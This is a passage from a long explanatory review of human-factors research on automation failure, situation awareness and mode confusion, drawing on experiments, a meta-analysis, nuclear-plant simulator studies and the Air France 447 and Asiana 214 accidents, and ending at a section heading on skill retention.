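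People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency (trusting automation so much that one stops checking it) and lapses of vigilance. They thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone given a route can follow it without knowing the alternatives, which they would have had to compare to choose one themselves. Similarly, memory experiments show that people remember material better if they produced it themselves.

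That explanation is plausible, but slow decisions and low awareness occurring together do not show that one caused the other. In slides from 2000, Endsley also separated detecting that a system has failed from understanding the state it is in. An operator can easily detect a blank screen but may then have a lot to work out, and may never notice a plausible wrong answer.

### What the measures miss

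Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they combine several measures. The best-known is Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning and asks questions about it. Many measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
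| SAGAT | Answers about the current situation while the displays are blank | Facts that people would normally look up instead of remembering |
| NASA-TLX | Ratings on six scales, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration | Brief peaks, and whether people use their spare capacity to watch the automation |
| Eye movements | Which displays people look at, and for how long | Whether they take in what they see |
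| Time to resume control | The delay between a failure and the person's response | Whether the response is right, and which part of it was slow |

People can look at information and take in little of it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

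One group of 14 did all this without help. The other three groups, also of 14, had a computer aid for the middle three of five 40-minute blocks:

- The least automated aid diagnosed the fault.
- The intermediate aid also listed the actions to take.
- The most automated aid also carried out those actions once the student approved.

While the aids worked, students who had one diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without one. The group with the most automated aid ordered the correct repair after an average of 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for the other two aided groups. That group's workload ratings also fell the most, then rose the most when the aid was gone.

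After 18 correct diagnoses in these blocks, each aid gave a wrong one. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and to check it, but 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

The readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. These 11 would have seemed careful if the researchers had counted only which readings they opened, but they spent less time on each one than the students who caught the error. The students who caught it slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues compare what the 11 did to looking without seeing.

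### Only one first failure

After that wrong diagnosis, the students knew from experience that their aid could make mistakes. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that the aid's failures affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice did. Other researchers have found that people often miss an automatic system's first failure but get better at detecting later ones. Only the first failure therefore reliably shows how people respond when they have no particular reason to expect trouble.

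First failures are hard to study because each person can experience only one. In the space-capsule experiment, the wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students with the least automated aid, seven with the intermediate one and five with the most automated one. These differences were not statistically significant, but groups of 14 are far too small to show that the degree of automation made no difference. Researchers would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 36% and 50%.

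Many researchers instead make the automation fail repeatedly, which gives them more data, but mostly about people who already expect failures. Even a laboratory test without this flaw probably understates the problem, because these students had worked with their aid for about two hours, while an operator may use a reliable system for years before it fails.

### Eighteen experiments combined

The main claim in dispute is that more automation improves routine performance but worsens recovery when the automation fails. Researchers call this the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

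In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested this claim with the meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised for relying on students. The experiments covered very different tasks, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the versions of automation within each experiment from least to most automated. A higher level and a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information, each counted as more automation.

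They then ranked the results, treating two versions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when there is no overall relation. It compares the versions in pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

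Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and the only significant difference is that the most automated one does better than the other two. Of the three pairs of versions, two are in the same order on automation and performance, and one is tied on performance, so tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.82.

The table shows the averages. The *p*-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if automation had no effect.

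| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

Automation clearly improves routine performance, but the evidence that it harms awareness and performance after a failure is much weaker. The *p*-values for these harms come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would double them, to about 0.06 for performance after failure and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have predicted the direction of the effect, but some of the experiments had results in the opposite direction.

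Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that studied it, showed essentially no relation in three and improved in one. Endsley and Kiris's experiment fits the trade-off well, with a tau of −0.84 for both recovery and awareness. But when Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people for *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, awareness tended to rise with automation. The participants' reported workload also rose, although automation is supposed to reduce it.

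Tau also ignores the size of an effect. In the last block of the space-capsule experiment, every student worked without an aid. Students who had used the two less automated aids kept the oxygen level in range better than in the first block, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak, and they found no such difference in how accurately or quickly the groups diagnosed faults. In the meta-analysis, the result counts as −0.82, the same value a severe drop in performance would have received.

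### Analysing information and choosing actions

Onnasch and her co-authors attached special importance to the boundary between automation that only gathers or analyses information and automation that also selects actions. In the six experiments that compared the two, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. They suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, much as Endsley and Kiris had argued. They recommended that designers who worry about recovery keep people involved in choosing actions and carrying them out.

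The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after returning to manual control, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, the space-capsule experiment, performance dropped only in the group whose aid carried out the actions. Students whose aid recommended actions did as well afterwards as those whose aid only diagnosed the fault, so the drop did not occur at the boundary the meta-analysis identified.

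Studies of wrong advice support the boundary better. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots a simulated aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Correct advice helped the pilots, but they did worse with wrong advice than with no aid. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in command-and-control decisions.

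More automation can also give people more time to check. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, one aid recommended actions and a more automated one carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the more automated aid spent longer checking its diagnoses, and they performed better when the aid failed completely. Practice and differences in time pressure may explain part of this, but the result suggests that recovery depends on what people do with the time automation saves them.

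### When more automation is worth it

Even if the trade-off were certain, a designer would need to know how often the automation fails and how much each failure costs. Suppose that some extra automation gains 4 units of value in every normal run, but costs 400 units more than the simpler system whenever it fails. If it fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the average benefit per run is:

4 × (1 − *p*) − 400 × *p*

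This is zero when *p* is 4 ÷ 404, or just under 1%. The extra automation gains about 2 units per run at a failure rate of 0.5% and loses about 4 at 2%.

Making the automation more reliable lowers *p*, but it may also make each failure worse, because people check less when a system almost never fails. For example, if engineers cut the failure rate from 0.8% to 0.4%, but operators become so unprepared that each failure causes a loss of 1,000 units instead of 400, the average benefit falls from about 0.8 units to roughly zero.

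A designer has to get figures like 4 and 400 from tests of the particular system, ideally with the people who will use it, because the meta-analysis ranks results without measuring how large they are.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the trade-off with eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews used software that displayed procedures and carried out varying amounts of the work, depending on the condition. Each crew worked under four conditions, one of them manual.

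The fault resembled the one at Three Mile Island. In each run, one relief valve stuck open when the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system. The procedure software could not go on to its next step, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the leak. Later in the run, a new disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the relief system operate again, so the stuck valve kept causing trouble.

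Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect of automation on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) had already presented this result alongside three related studies. In an experiment on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on recovery, awareness or workload. However, most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the software. In another study, automation started up a simulated plant from cold, and operators helped when something failed. Experts examined 17 episodes in which operators had probably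 fallen out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected. That study did not include a less automated version for comparison. They also tried to classify six realistic scenarios by level of automation, and found that almost any classification was possible, depending on how they calculated the level.

### The reply

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, four researchers, including Wickens and Onnasch, rejected the 2020 experiment as a test of the claim made in the meta-analysis, which three of them had worked on. They objected mainly that the plant had failed while the automation kept working. The trade-off concerns what happens when an aid stops working or gives wrong advice. An aid that still works might help a crew deal with a broken valve, so there is no reason to expect more automation to make things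 worse.

This objection is only partly right. The software was not faulty, but it could not get past the stuck valve, so the crew had to deal with it themselves. People commonly take over because automation cannot handle a situation. However, the experiment did not test software that gives wrong instructions, which is a different problem.

The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each run, the operators rated how important various measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, could have rated the relief valve as very important while believing it was closed. The finding that awareness rose with automation is therefore weak evidence of whether operators knew the state of the plant.

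Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off. This is true, but it matters less, because hardly anyone disputes the benefit to routine performance, and the experiment did measure recovery, which is what the dispute is about.

Another objection was that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a real difference. A later reanalysis added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no effect on response time or task performance. The researchers calculated a 94% chance (the statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, which largely answers the objection for effects of that size. However, the reanalysis did not add more first failures, because every crew met a stuck relief valve in every run and had reason to expect one after the first. Still,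 the crews did not all learn an easy solution, as some never found the right valve to close and others found it late.

The operators' opinions also fit the trade-off. With more automation, they reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the software. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. The operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software, and their measured performance did not get worse. But experienced operators may notice a risk that a few simulator runs do not reveal, so the ratings are a good reason to investigate further.

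Other realistic experiments do not settle the matter. Jamieson and Skraaning cited three against the trade-off, but these were small, and their results on recovery or high automation tended to support it. Calhoun and colleagues tested six people, who tended to respond more slowly with higher automation when it was unreliable. Cummings and Mitchell had only three people at each level of automation and found somewhat worse performance at the highest one. Metzger and Parasuraman studied 20 experienced air traffic controllers, who detected conflicts between aircraft better with a reliable aid but tended to do worse with an unreliable one than by hand. None of the three unfavourable results was statistically significant, so they neither establish the trade-off nor count strongly against it.

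### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the stuck valve led to a wider one about how to define automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that researchers define the term either too narrowly or too broadly. A narrow definition includes only breakdowns of the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A broad one includes any unexpected behaviour, so it is hard to tell what an experiment using it has tested.

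They wanted to include failures that arise from how parts of a system interact. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The software responded to that reading as its designers had programmed it to. Only switching automation off in an experiment would not reproduce this kind of failure.

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification. They noted that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them, and see any loss of that support as a failure of the automation, whatever caused it. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) puts the emphasis elsewhere, on whether the displays tell a crew what the automation is doing. Displays matter even when automation works as designed,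 because accidents can still follow if the crew misunderstands it.

From the operators' point of view, then, the stuck valve was a fairer test than Wickens and colleagues acknowledged. But the kind of failure helps predict how people respond. In the space-capsule experiment, the wrong diagnosis misled similar shares of students whichever aid they had, while losing the aid hurt only those who had used the most automated one. A single curve relating automation to recovery cannot describe both results. An AI assistant that confidently gives a wrong answer fails much like the aid with the wrong diagnosis, so whether users check the answer properly may matter more than how much of the task the assistant performs.

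The 2024 article drew fifteen commentaries, several of which called for more realistic failures in experiments. One classified the failures used in studies of automated driving and found only two studies with failures that arise from interactions between parts. Researchers at the Halden project in Norway, which ran the nuclear experiments, have begun testing how operators respond to such failures.

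Current evidence suggests that automation usually improves routine work and that people often recover poorly when it fails. Laboratory studies give modest support to the further claim that each increase in automation makes recovery worse, but nobody has convincingly shown this in experienced crews or ruled it out. For a better test, researchers could have trained crews work with reliable automation for weeks, then make it fail once without warning, and measure both routine work and recovery. This would be expensive because each crew would provide only one result.

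## Air France 447 and Asiana 214: pilots surprised by their automation

Accident investigations sometimes show how professionals respond when automation they have relied on for years fails without warning, which experiments can rarely do. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

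Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, but both flight recorders were still readable. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which computers use to calculate airspeed. The ice cleared within about a minute.

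### From a lost speed reading to a stall

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's flight-control computers normally limit the angle, so the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the control stick fully back. Engineers call such limits envelope protection.

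When the speed readings disagreed, the computers could not identify a correct one. They switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a mode without stall protection. A synthetic voice would still call out "Stall, stall", but the computers would no longer stop a pilot from raising the nose too far.

The crew needed to do little. In BEA's simulation, with no input on the stick, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left and its altitude hardly changed. The copilot flying instead raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and stalled near 38,000 feet.

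| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened | What the crew could tell | What they could not easily tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 seconds | Automatic thrust also disconnected, and the copilot flying raised the nose | They had to fly by hand, and something was wrong with the speed readings | Why the automation had disconnected |
| About 20 to 45 seconds | The aircraft climbed rapidly | The displays showed the climb, and the other copilot told his colleague to descend | What the copilot flying was doing with his stick, which was hard to see from the other seat |
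| 46 seconds | A stall warning began that lasted 54 seconds, and the aircraft shook | They could hear the warning and feel the shaking, both signs of a stall | The angle of attack, which no instrument displayed |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, and the warning stopped | The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up | That it was still stalled |
| From about 2 minutes | The copilot flying lowered the nose, and the warning started again | Lowering the nose seemed to set off the warning | Why the warning had stopped earlier |

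A function in the computers that monitored specifically for blocked probes triggered the change to alternate law. But the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. If it had shown that the airspeed was unreliable, the crew might have thought of the right procedure, which was to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and set a known pitch and engine thrust.

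The stall warning also worked as designed. Below 60 knots, the airflow is normally too weak for the angle-of-attack sensors to work properly, so the computers ignore their readings to prevent false warnings. Once the aircraft was deep in the stall, its measured speed fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, raised the measured speed and started the warning again. At least twice, the copilot then raised the nose, which silenced the warning.

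The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover when the captain returned, so this reversal probably did not cause the crash. But it helps explain why he never identified the stall. He had not seen the climb, and the warning kept stopping and starting.

### Explaining the nose-up inputs

The copilot's first pull on the stick is fairly easy to understand. The autopilot's disconnection had startled him, the aircraft was rolling, and the blocked probes made his altimeter show a false drop of about 300 feet. He had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. But none of this explains why he kept the nose up.

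The copilot may have followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot which way to steer. Before the speed readings failed, the bars showed how to stay at the cruising altitude. They disappeared when the readings failed and returned when at least two of them agreed, which happened several times. Just before the 54-second stall warning, the bars reappeared for almost a minute in a different mode, which showed how to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The only notice of this change was a short label at the top of the display. BEA calculated where the bars would have been and found that the copilot kept the nose close to them, on average slightly above. The bars cannot explain the start of the climb, though, because they were missing for most of the first ten seconds.

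He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The fault screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and pilots learned in theory classes that both excessive speed and a stall could make an aircraft shake. His words and actions during the stall support this explanation. He said he had the impression they had speed, and he cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the brakes on the wings.

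The BEA studied 13 other flights, on A330s and similar A340s, that had lost their speed readings in similar conditions. None of the crews used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and many pilots in a wider set of incidents considered it inconsistent with the situation. But all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits because their pilots held a steady attitude or descended, which was enough even without the right diagnosis. The Air France 447 crew was therefore typical in failing to diagnose the problem but unusual in climbing for so long.

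Courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the Air France 447 crash. A French court cleared Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Airways reports that the appeals court held them "solely and entirely responsible" because they could have dealt sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026). The BEA, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, listed the copilot's inputs among the causes, along with training, displays and the handling of earlier incidents.

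### Asiana 214 and the autothrottle

The Air France crew knew that their automation had disconnected, but the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 did not realise that theirs had stopped controlling the plane's speed. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. Three passengers died, and the other 304 people on board survived.

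The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777, and the instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how they lost automatic speed control:

1. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. But the altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb.
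2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a mode called "hold".
3. In "hold", the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

The pilot expected the autothrottle to add power if the aircraft became too slow. It would have in most situations, because the 777 automatically engages the autothrottle at low speed, but this function does not work in "hold". In the NTSB's words, he had a "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic".

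At 500 feet, Asiana 214 was only slightly above the correct path, and its speed had just fallen to the target of 137 knots. Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because the engines were at idle and the speed was still falling. The aircraft was also descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late for the aircraft to do so.

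The pilots of Asiana 214 had inadvertently stopped the automatic throttle from controlling speed, but it was still on, which probably made the mistake harder to notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) incorrectly reported that they had shut it off. After the autopilot disconnected, the instructor turned off one pilot's flight director but left his own on. If both had been off at the same moment, the automatic throttle would have resumed controlling speed and held 137 knots, which would have changed the outcome.

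A wrong mental model explains why the pilot did not add power, but not why three pilots failed to see the falling airspeed on a display in front of them. The NTSB also blamed fatigue, high workload, expectation and reliance on automation, and criticised the crew for not announcing the modes they selected. But a test pilot from the US Federal Aviation Administration had been surprised by similar autothrottle behaviour in the Boeing 787 in 2010, so the misunderstanding was not limited to one trainee.

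### What pilots fail to predict

Mode confusion means acting as if an automatic system were in one mode when it is in another. It was a familiar problem long before Asiana 214. In the 1980s Earl Wiener reported that pilots often asked three questions about their automation: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

When Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it still surprised them. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) tried to find out what the surprises were. They sent 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline a questionnaire about the flight management system and asked them to describe specific incidents. The system is a computer that can fly a whole planned route. Pilots can type a route into it or use a panel to select simpler modes, such as holding a heading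 or descending at a fixed rate.

Of the 135 pilots who replied, 67% said that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that there were modes or features they did not understand. These percentages may be too high for pilots in general, because those with a story to tell were more likely to reply. The incidents are more useful than the percentages:

| What surprised pilots | Reports | Example |
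|---|---|---|
| The computer rejected what they typed | 54 | Three versions of the software required different formats |
| How the computer planned and flew a descent | 38 | The aircraft did not start down at the planned point |
| The mode changed without a command | 28 | The aircraft left a fixed rate of descent because its speed had moved out of range |
| The flight director gave odd commands | 11 | The bars called for an abrupt change of pitch |
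| It was unclear which target the computer was following | 10 | An altitude set on the panel overrode the planned descent |

In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so but did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the pilots worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The aircraft accelerated to its maximum speed and set off an alert at air traffic control.

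Without any malfunction, the computer used an old number that the pilots had forgotten, and it did not show them how that number would affect the descent. Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots became proficient in standard tasks but had gaps in their understanding of how the system's parts worked together, and that displays made these gaps hard to notice. The system's flexibility added to the difficulty. Ten pilots complained that they had to learn and choose between too many ways to do the same thing.

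Pilots' reports are good evidence of which situations cause trouble, but pilots can report only the surprises they noticed, so the two researchers also tested 20 experienced pilots in a simulator. When asked how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, most said they would pull the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, which at that speed would have pushed the throttles forward again. In 2007 Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed and altitude much more than the mode labels, often missed automatic mode changes, and sometimes looked at a label without understanding its implications.

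These results suggest that training alone will not prevent mode confusion, because a pilot who knows every mode may still not know which one is active. Designers can help by removing modes or making each mode behave consistently. The NTSB recommended both simpler design and better training after Asiana 214. Software agents can confuse people in a similar way, for example when a user thinks a coding agent is only planning changes but it is in a mode that carries them out.

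### Brittleness and resilience

David Woods, who ran these studies with Nadine Sarter, later helped found resilience engineering with Erik Hollnagel. They started by observing that every system has limits and that events eventually exceed them. A brittle system works well up to its limits and then fails abruptly.

Some brittle systems hide how close they are to failing. The autopilot of the Boeing 747SP did this by compensating for the lost engine power until it reached its limit. Woods calls this pattern decompensation. A display of how much correction the autopilot was using would have warned the crew earlier.

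The automation on Air France 447 was brittle in another way. The autopilot disconnected within about a second of the speed readings failing, which made the failure obvious, as Bainbridge wanted. But the crew had to take over an aircraft with fewer automatic protections and deal with a list of messages at the same time. A less brittle design could have held the existing pitch and thrust for a minute while alerting the crew that the airspeed was unreliable.

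Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch when events go beyond what anyone planned for. A well-known example is US Airways flight 1549. In January 2009, five months before the Air France crash, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust. The checklist for this emergency assumed the aircraft was at high altitude and had plenty of time. The captain started a small backup generator in the tail long before the checklist called for it. That kept the flight-control computers powered and the envelope protection working, and all 155 people on board survived a landing on the Hudson River.

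Hollnagel applied similar ideas to organisations. He proposed that a resilient organisation can respond to events, monitor what is happening, anticipate problems and learn from experience. Airbus, Air France and the safety authorities had done some of this with the pitot probes. They had exchanged a lot of information about icing, and Air France had started replacing the probes. The first of its aircraft received new ones two days before the accident. But crews had kept failing to use the procedure meant to make the fault safe, and nobody had acted on this. BEA's investigators thought that regulators and manufacturers had assumed too readily that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure.

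### Can anyone test resilience engineering?

Critics object that resilience is hard to measure and that its advocates can use it to explain any outcome after the event. If a crew is called resilient only because it coped, the concept can't help predict which crews will cope. Hollnagel himself made a similar complaint about other people's concepts in 2004, when he and Sidney Dekker argued that terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness merely relabel what went wrong and can't be proved false.

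The objection is weakest for machines, because engineers can push a system beyond its design limits in small steps and record how quickly its performance falls. A simulator test of the A330 with one, two and three blocked probes would have shown a sudden loss of protection, and engineers could have called the design brittle before any accident.

It is stronger for crews and organisations. Hollnagel developed questions for rating the four abilities, but the answers depend on the respondents' judgement. To validate the ratings, researchers would have to show that organisations with high scores later handle surprises better than those with low scores. Airline accidents are too rare for that, so researchers would need to count smaller incidents or create surprises in simulators.

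Some of the field's advice can be tested by experiment. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues had ten pilots practise control problems in varied and unpredictable scenarios, while another ten practised the same responses in a predictable way. The first group then handled an unexpected problem better. The groups were small, and the result supports a particular kind of training more than a general theory. But the experiment could have shown that the training didn't help, which makes it more useful than explaining another accident in terms of resilience.

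Resilience engineering also lacks a method for deciding how large a reserve of staff, time and equipment to keep. There are good reasons to keep some, because it helps in emergencies that nobody foresaw, but it costs money every day.

### Accident rates and the case for more protection

Flying became much safer during the decades when autopilots, flight management systems and automatic warnings became standard, although a list of accidents involving automation can give the impression that automation has made it more dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

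Automation is not the only reason flying has become safer, because engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training improved too. Comparing generations of aircraft in service at the same time controls for some of these improvements. In Airbus's accident statistics, jets with computerised cockpits have had fewer fatal accidents per flight than older ones, and jets with envelope protection have had fewer still. The difference is especially large for accidents in which the crew lost control in flight, which are several times rarer in jets with envelope protection.

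Airbus sells protected aircraft, so it has an interest in this comparison. Newer aircraft may also belong to airlines with more money for maintenance and training. But the benefit is largest for the kind of accident that envelope protection is supposed to prevent, and that is harder to explain by airline wealth alone. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, took a similar view when he presented the findings on Asiana 214. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes him saying that the crew relied too much on systems they did not fully understand, but also that "automation has made aviation safer."

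Both accidents can support an argument for more automation. Air France 447 stalled only after it lost its automatic stall protection. Its angle-of-attack sensors were still working when the climb began, so a design that relied less on airspeed might have kept some limit on how far the pilot could raise the nose. The Boeing 787 can estimate its airspeed from the angle of attack and other measurements if its airspeed probes fail. If the autothrottle on Asiana 214 had guarded against low speed in every mode, as the pilot believed it did, it would have added power. Making the automation work as pilots expect may be more reliable than teaching every pilot about an exception.

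The main argument against this is that protection can act on false information. In October 2008, a faulty unit on another A330, Qantas flight 72, sent out wrong angle-of-attack readings as the plane cruised off Western Australia. The flight-control computers reacted to a stall that was not happening and pushed the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Software also acted on a faulty sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

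That is a reason to design protection more carefully rather than give it up. The original 737 MAX software relied on one sensor at a time. After the crashes, Boeing changed it to compare two sensors, act only once for each event, and never push the nose down harder than the pilots could counter by pulling back.

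## Pilots' manual skills and the rules meant to preserve them

Automatic protection reduces how often pilots have to fly by hand, so they get less practice for when they must. The copilot flying Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators' skills fade without use, an effect psychologists call skill decay. Skill decay is hard to measure in working airline pilots because nearly all of them use automation and few were tested before they started.

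### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested seven captains and nine first officers who were flying the Boeing 747-400 for American airlines. They had about 17,800 hours of flying experience on average. In a simulator, each pilot flew into an airport that was unfamiliar to most of them, with less and less automation:

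- In the first condition, the autopilot flew the route and the autothrottle controlled the speed.
- In the second, the pilot moved the controls by hand but followed the flight director's steering bars, and the autothrottle stayed on.
- In the third, the pilot also worked out each correction from the basic instruments.

Pilots flew fairly well by hand, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 8% of assignments with the autopilot, 23% when they followed the flight director by hand and 15% with the basic instruments alone. Altitude errors of more than 300 feet rose from 2% with the autopilot to 10% in both hand-flown conditions. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pilots had more trouble in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where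 they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the hand-flown conditions.

The pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. All had learned to do this in training, but none had practised it recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment correctly. Their mistakes came later, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged where they had to abandon the landing, most by several miles, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

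Finally, Casner and colleagues made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such failures:

| What failed | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who found the cause | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| The pilot's heading display was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
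| Every airspeed display was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. After the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half had no more than two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, while the rest had between four and thirteen.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that people lose their thinking skills if they use the time automation saves to think about something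 else instead of following what it is doing. That is plausible, but the study had 16 pilots and didn't experimentally vary their attention, so it could equally be that weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

The study also did not include an earlier test of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing odd instrument readings, which three of the 16 said they had not practised much even in training. A 10-knot error in speed is also hard to compare with a wrong heading, so the claim that one kind of skill lasted better than the other depends partly on where the researchers set their thresholds.

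### Why some skills last longer than others

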